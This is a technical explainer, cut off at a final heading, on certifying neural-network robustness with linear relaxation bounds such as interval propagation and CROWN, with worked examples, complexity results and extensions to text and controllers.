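# Certified robustness of neural networks through linear relaxation bounds, and why the certificates are worst-case guarantees

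## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same correct answer for every input in a stated range. The network is usually an image classifier, and the certificate proves that its label for a given photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Many researchers began working on such proofs around 2017, after several years of finding that tiny changes to an input could change the output of otherwise accurate networks. A widely used method for computing certificates is linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), which bounds each nonlinear step of a network above and below with linear functions. Its standard algorithm is CROWN.

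### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. The activation in most of this work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. With h⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, a network of L layers computes

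z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and h⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

taking the maximum separately for each neuron. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾ are the class scores, one number per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

Let y be the correct class and j a rival. The margin is the difference of their scores,

m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x).

If an image of a handwritten 3 scores 5.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "7", the margin against "7" is 0.5. The classification is right as long as the margin against every other digit is positive.

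Small changes to the input can push a margin below zero. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In the stock illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human.

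*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that making such a copy takes little computation. The method determines whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it. With ε = 0.007, this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. This step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

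"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a mostly arithmetic explanation of why small perturbations can cause a classifier to make errors. When a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size w, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·w·n. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. The paper's simplest test used a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Its error rose to 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

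Random noise behaves differently because its positive and negative effects on the network's output mostly cancel. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network trained without noise. A network can therefore handle typical disturbances well and still misclassify an input under the worst one.

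### The perturbation set and the words "for all"

A guarantee needs a stated set of inputs over which it holds, the perturbation set S. Most often S is a ball around a given input x₀, meaning all points within distance ε of it, and the choice of distance matters a good deal:

- The ℓ∞ ball contains every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i. Every pixel may move by up to ε, independently of the others.
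- The ℓ2 ball contains every x whose ordinary straight-line distance from x₀, the square root of Σᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)², is at most ε. The pixels share one budget.

Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel has moved by the full ε, is at a straight-line distance of 28ε from the centre, because √784 = 28. A radius therefore means little unless the type of distance is specified. S can also be a set other than a ball, such as the rotations of an image up to some angle or a range of settings for the network's own weights.

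The certificate is then a proof of the statement

for all x in S and every rival j ≠ y: m_j(x) > 0.

Equivalently, the smallest margin in S is positive. To show this, it is enough to compute a provable lower bound on that margin and find that the bound is positive.

This is an unusual claim about a neural network because it must hold for all points in S. A single violation makes it false, however rare violations are, and testing a billion points without finding one does not prove it. The claim also does not depend on how likely each input is, so an input that only an adversary would construct counts the same as one that a dusty lens might produce.

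Testing cannot establish a statement of this kind. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that even if each pixel of an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try, a number with 237 digits. The practical alternative is an attack, a program that searches S for an input with a low margin. An attack that succeeds settles the matter, because it produces a counterexample. An attack that fails shows only that this attack failed, and a better search might succeed. In terms of the margin,

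certified lower bound ≤ true smallest margin ≤ smallest margin any attack has found.

Attacks approach the true value from above and proofs approach it from below, so only a proof can show that it is positive.

Early defences show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, list methods that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones, including defensive distillation and an early form of training on adversarial examples. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, report that attackers had broken many of the defences in papers at one recent ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, before its review period ended.

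### Proved, refuted, unknown

The specification is the property to be proved, such as that every margin is positive on S. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every case given enough time.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or neither. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports all three outcomes. The paper tests a complete verifier, also called Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. One specification required the score for the advice "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder was distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For a different specification, which limited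 the advice that one network could give when the vertical separation was large, it found a violating input, confirming a fault already seen in simulations.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin and reports "robust" if the bound is positive and "unknown" if it is not. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a recent variant of CROWN. Suppose the true smallest margin is 0.3 and the computed bound is −0.2. The network is robust on S, but the verifier reports "unknown", so an "unknown" network may or may not be robust. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their own method, used as a detector, flags every adversarial example of the permitted size but also some harmless inputs.

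### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier may have to examine too many cases to be practical every time. If the value entering a ReLU stays positive for all inputs in S, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if the value stays negative, the ReLU outputs zero. Either way, the neuron acts as a linear function on S. The additional cases come from neurons where this value can take either sign. A verifier identifies them by their pre-activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits on the value entering the ReLU. If these bounds have opposite signs, the neuron is called unstable.

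With no unstable neurons, the whole network is linear on S, and finding its smallest margin is easy. With one, there are two cases to check, on and off, each a linear problem. Every further unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so ten give 1,024 and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good search methods discard most cases without checking them. For the distant-intruder property, Katz and colleagues needed about 1.5 million case splits over the 41 successful proofs. This was a tiny fraction of the possible total, but it still took more than four and a half days of computation. Computation time also depends on the size of S. At one input to one of these networks, Reluplex proved robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds, and within a radius of 0.1 in about four hours.

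Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the explosion altogether? Probably not for all networks. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each naming three yes/no variables or their negations, and the task is to find an assignment that makes at least one entry in each clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

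1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A final neuron adds up the n clauses, and its output reaches n only if the input solves the puzzle. A fast way to decide whether any permitted input produces the output n would therefore be a fast way to solve every 3-SAT puzzle. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violating input exists. A certificate answers the opposite question, which is hard for the same reason.)

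*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. This is consistent with the difficulty coming from the neurons' on/off choices, each of which doubles the number of cases.

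Approximating the answer can also be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest change that flips a prediction, measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the ℓ1 distance). They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be far easier to verify. But they imply that, if P ≠ NP, a sound verifier that always finishes quickly must leave some true specifications unproved.

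Most practical verifiers relax the problem by replacing each ReLU with a simpler constraint that allows everything the ReLU allows and more. The smallest margin under these looser constraints cannot be higher than the true smallest margin, so if it is positive, the true one is positive too.

### Three measures of accuracy

A certificate applies to one input and its perturbation set, so researchers evaluate a whole network over a set of test inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of these inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point in their perturbation sets. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved this, so it cannot exceed robust accuracy.

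In an invented example, a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 15 of those 95, and a verifier proves robustness for 60. The clean accuracy is 95% and the certified accuracy is 60%. The robust accuracy is between 60% and 80%, because neither the attack nor the verifier settles the remaining 20 correctly classified images. A low certified accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the verifier is weak.

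### The main families and the first linear methods

Linear relaxation is one of several ways to compute a certificate. Exact search, as in Reluplex, works through the on/off cases with a logic or integer programming solver. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the scores can change as the input moves, then use that bound to convert the margin at x₀ into a safe radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten years of networks built for this purpose. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

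The linear methods grew out of exact search. In 2017, Rüdiger Ehlers's solver Planet already enclosed each ReLU between linear constraints, as one step in a larger combinatorial search. In November of that year, Wong and Kolter used the enclosure itself as the certificate. They took the non-convex set of all outputs that the permitted perturbations can produce and surrounded it with a convex set. If no point in the larger set changes the label, no permitted perturbation does. They also showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound, and that this is fast enough to use during training. At the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues were working on a different convex relaxation, semidefinite programming, for networks with one hidden layer.

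In April 2018, Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin, which bounds each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines. On small networks it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but it certified a smaller radius than the exact one. That November, Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, chosen for each neuron, and extends the method from ReLU to other activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. It could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons at one input in about a minute on a single processor core. In January 2019, Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published DeepPoly, which reached very similar bounds using program analysis, a field whose long-established methods compute on whole sets of values at once.

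Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced the name LiRPA in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* for this existing group of algorithms, many of which were independent discoveries of much the same idea. They also released software that derives the bounds automatically for general network architectures. There is now an annual competition for verifiers, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

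## How linear bounds are carried through a network

The method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLU neurons whose outputs add up to

g(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the correct class has a constant score c and a rival class has score g, so the margin is c − g. Each of the two inputs ranges over [−1, 1], so the perturbation set S is a square, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. A certificate requires a proven upper bound on g over S that is below c.

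We can find the exact maximum of g by considering which neurons are on. When both are on, g = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, g = x₁ + |x₂|, which is also at most 2. When both are off, g = 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, and with c = 3.5 the true smallest margin is 1.5. Larger networks have too many cases for this, so they require a bound that doesn't involve checking each one.

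### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron forward through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

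μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output interval runs from the ReLU of the lower end to the ReLU of the upper end. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so both hidden neurons receive values in [−2, 2] and output values in [0, 2]. IBP therefore bounds g between 0 and 4. The lower bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the network is robust.

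For g to equal 4, both neurons would have to output 2 at the same point. But x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Each interval is exact, but the pair contains no information about how the neurons depend on the same inputs, and this loss recurs at every layer of a deep network.

Some of the loss of precision can be avoided at the last layer. Suppose that a hidden value h lies in [0, 2], the correct class scores h + 1 and the rival scores h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the margin, although the true margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the rival's row of weights from the correct class's row before bounding the difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same step for CROWN. The weights of earlier layers cannot simply be merged because there is a ReLU between them.

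### Two lines around each neuron

Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. For each neuron they use a pair of lines in place of a pair of numbers. Let z be the value entering a ReLU, with proven pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. For a stable neuron both lines coincide with the ReLU: they are z itself if l ≥ 0, and zero if u ≤ 0. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the linear relaxation is

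αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph bends only upward, so this line is never below it on [l, u]. Outside [l, u] the line falls below the ReLU, so the pre-activation bounds must be correct. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and is valid for every z, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

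The upper line is the lowest possible one, but α is a free choice. Over [l, u], the area between the ReLU and the lower line is

(1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller. CROWN picks α by this rule. Fast-Lin's parallel lines correspond to α = u/(u − l). Wong and Kolter had derived their bound through linear programming duality, but *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) points out that it coincides with Fast-Lin's. Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on the two large ReLU networks in their main comparison, using up to about 2.3 times the computation.

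IBP also bounds the neuron with two lines, but both are horizontal, at heights 0 and u. Because they have no slope, they carry no information about how the neuron depends on its inputs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats IBP, Fast-Lin and CROWN as different choices of line within a single framework.

A smooth activation needs other lines but the same idea. The graphs of tanh and the sigmoid bend upward for negative z and downward for positive z. When the whole range is positive, the chord between the two end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On [0, 1], for instance, tanh z stays between 0.761z and 0.787z + 0.069. When the whole range is negative, the chord and the tangent swap roles. When the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0, where

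(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d),

with σ for the activation and σ′ for its slope. There is no closed formula for d, but a binary search finds it. If d turns out to be beyond u, the chord serves as the upper line. The lower line mirrors this construction from the right end point. Zhang and colleagues report that such activations add only about 20% to the running time.

### The backward pass

CROWN starts from the margin and works back toward the input, keeping at every stage a linear function that is provably no greater than the margin. In the notation of the previous section, with weights W⁽ᵏ⁾, biases b⁽ᵏ⁾, pre-activations z⁽ᵏ⁾ and hidden values h⁽ᵏ⁾, the margin against class j is at first exactly linear in the last hidden layer:

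m_j(x) = v·h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d.

Here v is row y of W⁽ᴸ⁾ minus row j, and d is the corresponding difference of biases. The algorithm then repeats two steps for k = L − 1, L − 2, …, 1.

1. Remove the ReLU. Each term vᵢhᵢ gives way to a linear term that is no larger. If vᵢ is positive or zero, the lower line replaces hᵢ. If vᵢ is negative, the upper line replaces it, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For an unstable neuron the new coefficient on zᵢ is aᵢ = vᵢαᵢ in the positive case and aᵢ = vᵢuᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) in the negative case. In the negative case the constant d also drops by |vᵢ|uᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ).
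2. Remove the weights. Substituting z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ gives new coefficients v = aW⁽ᵏ⁾ on the layer before and adds a·b⁽ᵏ⁾ to d. This step is exact.

After the last round, h⁽⁰⁾ = x, so the bound has the form m_j(x) ≥ w·x + b. The same procedure with the two lines exchanged gives an upper bound on any output.

In the example the margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both coefficients are −1, so the upper lines apply. With l = −2 and u = 2, each upper line is z/2 + 1, and therefore

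3.5 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2.

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives 1.5 − x₁. The two x₂ terms cancel, and intervals cannot express this cancellation. The rival score g is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The margin is at least 0.5, so CROWN certifies the prediction, which IBP could not do.

The bound is still 1 above the true maximum of 2. At (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1 and output 1, while each upper line is at 1.5. The relaxation causes this excess of 0.5 per neuron, because the linear algebra after it is exact.

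Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds. A lower bound on g has positive coefficients, so it uses the lower lines and equals α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂). Because u = |l| here, the area rule does not determine α. Zhang and colleagues break such ties with α = 1, which gives g ≥ 2x₁ and a worst-case value of −2. Xu and colleagues use α = 0, which gives g ≥ 0, the true minimum and the same bound that IBP finds. They also note that a relaxation with α = 0 throughout is always at least as tight as IBP's. A later refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes numerically.

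### From a linear function to a number

Concretization, the last step, takes the minimum of w·x + b over the perturbation set. For a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓp distance, the result is

lower bound = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

To derive it, we write x = x₀ + εy, where y has ℓp length at most 1. Only the term εw·y varies. The largest value of w·y over such y is by definition the dual norm of w, which is the ℓq norm for the ℓp distance. The unit ball is symmetric, so the smallest value is −‖w‖q.

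In the ℓ∞ ball, the worst-case perturbation moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the linear bound by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack applies the same calculation to the network instead of the linear bound. In the ℓ2 ball, the worst-case perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector w and lowers the bound by ε times the Euclidean length of w. In the ℓ1 ball, the entire change of ε goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

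In the example, w = (−1, 0), b = 1.5, x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so the formula gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as before. If S is the unit disc instead of the square, the formula applies twice, first to the pre-activations and then to the output. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length √2, so both pre-activations lie between −√2 and √2. The upper lines become z/2 + √2/2, which gives g ≤ x₁ + √2. Since x₁ is at most 1 on the disc, g is at most about 2.41 and the margin is at least about 1.09.

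The lines depend on ε through l and u, so in general no formula gives the largest radius at which a certificate holds. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds at each trial radius. In the example, the hidden layer has no biases, so the bounds and the true maximum of g are proportional to ε. For a square of half-width ε, IBP gives g ≤ 4ε, CROWN gives g ≤ 3ε, and the true maximum is 2ε. With c = 3.5, IBP certifies every radius below 0.875 and CROWN every radius below about 1.17, while the network is robust for every radius below 1.75.

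### Why the bound is sound

The proof is an induction over the layers, from the output backward. The claim is that after each round of the two steps,

m_j(x) ≥ v·h⁽ᵏ⁾(x) + d for every x in S,

where v and d are the current coefficients and constant.

At the start the two sides are equal. Suppose the claim holds at layer k, and take any x in S. The pre-activation bounds hold at x, so each zᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ] and the two lines enclose hᵢ. By the choice of line, each term vᵢhᵢ is at least as large as its replacement, and so is the sum. Substituting the weights is an identity, so it preserves the inequality. The claim therefore holds at layer k − 1 and, by induction, at the input, where it becomes m_j(x) ≥ w·x + b. The minimum of w·x + b over S therefore cannot exceed the margin at any point of S.

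This argument assumed that the pre-activation bounds are correct, which can be proved by a second induction, from the input forward. The pre-activations of the first layer are linear in x, so concretization gives their exact range. If the bounds for layers 1 to k − 1 are correct, then so are the bounds for layer k, because the argument above uses only those earlier layers when a neuron of layer k is treated as the output.

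A poor choice of α or loose values of l and u make the bound looser but never false, at least in exact arithmetic. The inequality also holds separately at each x. At (−1, 0), for instance, the linear function from the example guarantees a margin of 2.5, while the true margin is 3.5. Concretization discards these pointwise bounds and keeps only the lowest value.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

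The original CROWN algorithm follows the same forward induction. It bounds each neuron in the second layer with a backward pass from that neuron, uses these bounds to draw the lines for that layer, then bounds the third layer, and continues in this way up to the margins. For m layers of n neurons each, the passes from layer k take on the order of kn³ operations, because each of the n neurons needs its own row of coefficients at every earlier layer. The total over all layers is on the order of m²n³, compared with mn² for one ordinary evaluation of the network.

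Many of these passes are unnecessary. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program that runs IBP first and starts backward passes only from the neurons that IBP leaves unstable. The relaxation of a stable neuron is already exact, so a tighter range would not improve it. The program also skips the first layer, where intervals are exact when S is a box.

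A cheaper alternative is to carry linear functions forward. Forward mode stores for every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are both linear in the input, and computes each layer's functions from those of the layer before. Xu and colleagues compare the modes on a network with two hidden layers and no biases. With

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂),

its output is

f = −2·max(0, 4a − 2b) + max(0, 2a + b),

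for x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. They set α = 0 for every unstable neuron. The true range of f is −33 to about 18.9. IBP gives −56 to 32, forward mode −56 to 24.3, and a backward pass from the output −42 to 24.3.

The lower bounds differ because of when each method picks its lines. The value 4a − 2b ranges from −36 to 28, so its ReLU has the upper line 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. The value 2a + b is never negative and passes through unchanged. The backward pass collects everything that multiplies a and b before it goes further:

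f ≥ −3.5a + 1.75b − 31.5 + 2a + b = −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.

Backward mode picks a line for a only at this point, and it picks the upper one because the coefficient −1.5 is negative. Forward mode has already turned 4a − 2b and 2a + b into separate functions of x, using the upper line for a to bound 4a − 2b from above and the lower line for a to bound 2a + b from below. The same neuron is therefore treated as high in one place and low in another, and the partial cancellation between −3.5a and 2a is lost. IBP makes the same error with shared inputs, one layer earlier. In a network with a single hidden layer, such as the running example, the two modes give the same bounds.

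A backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient for each output it bounds. Forward mode stores one coefficient per input for every neuron, so the computation and memory it needs grow with the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore also use hybrids, which obtain the pre-activation bounds from a faster method and run the backward pass only from the final outputs. The table gives rough figures for a digit classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 classes.

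| Method | Source of the pre-activation bounds | Rough cost, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | 2 |
| IBP, then backward | intervals | 10 |
| Forward | linear functions carried forward | 800 |
| Forward, then backward | linear functions carried forward | 800 |
| Backward throughout (CROWN) | a backward pass from each hidden neuron | 2,000 |

The hybrid of IBP and a single backward pass is called CROWN-IBP. Its bounds can be much looser in deep networks, where wide intervals make more neurons unstable and raise their upper lines. In Xu and colleagues' small network, the bounds would be no looser, because IBP already gives the range −36 to 28 for the one unstable neuron in the second layer. Forward mode takes less computation when a network has few inputs and many outputs, as some image generators do.

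*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes an intermediate version of CROWN in which each backward pass stops after at most v layers. The pass then substitutes the linear functions of the input that earlier passes produced for the layer where it stops. With v = 1, every bound comes directly from the linear functions of the previous layer, much as in forward mode.

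Even the variants that need more computation are practical for medium-sized networks on present hardware. LeCates and Wu timed α-CROWN, which repeats the passes while adjusting the slopes, on CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. With 20 rounds of adjustment on one A100 GPU, their program took an average of 13 seconds per problem, and the older auto_LiRPA library took 25. Without a GPU, and with a limit of five minutes per problem, auto_LiRPA finished only 100 of the 200 problems.

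### Networks that are not a simple chain

The derivation so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next one, but many modern networks are built differently. A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, and a transformer, the usual architecture for language, multiplies computed values together. Before 2020, researchers derived and programmed the bounds separately for each such architecture. Xu and colleagues' algorithm works on any computational graph, a diagram in which each node is one elementary operation and the arrows show which results it uses.

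The algorithm keeps a coefficient matrix Aᵢ for every node i and one running constant d, and preserves the inequality

output ≥ Σᵢ Aᵢhᵢ(x) + d for every x in S,

where hᵢ is the value computed at node i. At first the output node has coefficient 1 (the identity matrix, if there are several outputs) and all other nodes have 0. To process a node, the algorithm replaces its term with a linear bound in terms of the nodes that feed it, adds the resulting coefficients to theirs, and resets its own to zero. Each type of operation needs only one such replacement rule. For a ReLU it is the sign rule above, and for a matrix multiplication with fixed weights it is exact.

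The order of processing matters when a value feeds several later nodes. Take r = x − max(0, x) for x in [−1, 1], a small residual connection. For a lower bound, the direct path gives x the coefficient 1, and the path through the ReLU contributes −x/2 − 1/2, from the upper line. Adding the two gives r ≥ x/2 − 1/2, which is at least −1, the true minimum. Bounding the two paths separately would give −1 − 1 = −2. The algorithm therefore counts, for each node, how many later nodes still have to send it coefficients, and processes the node only when that count reaches zero. Xu and colleagues prove by induction that this handles every node exactly once and leaves nonzero coefficients only on the inputs of the graph. The bound is sound, as before, because each replacement preserves the inequality.

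Multiplication of two varying quantities requires a rule of its own. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and expanding the product gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The other ends of the two ranges give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. This rule lets the graph's inputs include the network's weights, so the perturbation set can be a range of weights as well as a range of images.

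A graph can also contain more than one network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, apply the method to controllers. To prove that a controlled system settles down, they use an energy-like function V that must fall at every time step. They bound V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), where π is the controller and f computes the next state. If π and V are both neural networks, the graph contains the controller once and V twice, and the state x enters it along several paths. The algorithm needs no change, because every node is still an operation with a known rule. Li and colleagues list division, sine, exponentials and softmax among the supported operations.

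### Perturbation sets other than balls

The backward pass uses the perturbation set S only in the pre-activation bounds and the final minimum, so the method extends to any set over which a program can minimize a linear function. In Xu and colleagues' text example, the input is a sentence of n words w₁, …, wₙ, and an adversary may replace up to δ of them, each with a synonym from its own list. The network receives each word w as a vector, its embedding e(w).

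The linear bound then has the form b + Σᵢ ωᵢ·e(ŵᵢ), where ŵᵢ is the word actually in position i and ωᵢ holds the coefficients for that position. Trying every sentence would take too long. With 20 words, five synonyms for each and up to six replacements, there are about 657 million sentences. Dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to shorter versions of the problem, avoids the enumeration. Let G(i, j) be the smallest value of the bound over the first i words with exactly j of them replaced. Word i is either unchanged or replaced by its most harmful synonym, so

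G(i, j) = min{ G(i−1, j) + ωᵢ·e(wᵢ), G(i−1, j−1) + min over synonyms w′ of ωᵢ·e(w′) },

starting from G(0, 0) = b and leaving out impossible cases, such as more replacements than words. The lower bound is the smallest of G(n, 0), …, G(n, δ). For the 20-word sentence this takes 100 evaluations of synonyms and a table of fewer than 150 entries. Sorting would work equally well. Each position contributes its own separate amount to the sum, so the worst sentence replaces the δ words whose replacement lowers the bound most.

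The same separation shows how much each part of an input contributes to the worst case. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain classifications. It adds up the worst-case contributions of a set of pixels, and if the total leaves the margin positive, all of those pixels can vary together without changing the label. The remaining pixels are then enough to guarantee the prediction.

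Xu and colleagues tested the text version on sentiment classifiers that had not been specially trained for robustness. For a transformer with a clean accuracy of 82.0%, forward bounds followed by a backward pass gave a certified accuracy of 65.0% against one replaced word and 38.7% against up to six. IBP certified 0.6% in both cases. Allowing fewer replacements does not improve its result, because the interval for each word must cover all of that word's synonyms, whatever happens to the rest of the sentence. An LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time, had a clean accuracy of 84.9%, but the linear bounds certified none of its test sentences, even against a single replacement.

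## How far the bound lies from the true worst case

The relaxation gap is the true minimum margin over the perturbation set S, minus the certified lower bound. The gap is never negative for a sound method, and a gap of zero means the bound is exact. In the running example with c = 3.5, the true minimum margin is 1.5. CROWN's bound is 0.5 and IBP's is −0.5, so their gaps are 1 and 2.

The gap prevents a proof whenever it is at least as large as the true minimum. With c = 2.5, the true smallest margin is 0.5, but CROWN's bound is −0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The rest of this section uses c = 2.5 because certifying this case requires a better method than CROWN.

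### What widens the gap

A stable neuron adds nothing to the gap, since its relaxation is exact. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where its height is u|l|/(u − l). Suppose the pre-activation range has centre μ and radius r. The neuron is stable as long as r ≤ |μ|. Beyond that, the height at zero is

(r² − μ²)/(2r).

With μ = 1, this is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2 and about 1.9 at r = 4. Enlarging S therefore makes more neurons unstable and loosens the relaxation of neurons that were already unstable.

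The errors of separate neurons can also add up. Summing the outputs of k copies of the example network, each with its own two inputs, gives a network with 2k unstable neurons. Its true maximum is 2k and CROWN's bound is 3k, so the gap is k. In a trained network, each neuron's error is multiplied by its coefficient in the backward pass, so some neurons contribute far more to the gap than others.

Depth compounds the problem because loose bounds in one layer widen the next layer's pre-activation ranges. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which baseline networks predict a system's next state and the set of possible outputs at each time step becomes the input set for the next. The sets are zonotopes, each a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. Relaxing each ReLU with two parallel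 lines, as Fast-Lin does, produces sets of this shape. Every enclosure stayed finite with three layers, but with eight the median size passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30.

The total number of layers doesn't explain this by itself, since 33 steps through three layers make 99 layers and 11 steps through eight make only 88. Each step probably multiplies the excess width by some factor that is larger for the deeper network. The procedure also simplifies the zonotope after every step, which loosens the bound somewhat further.

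### The limit for one neuron at a time

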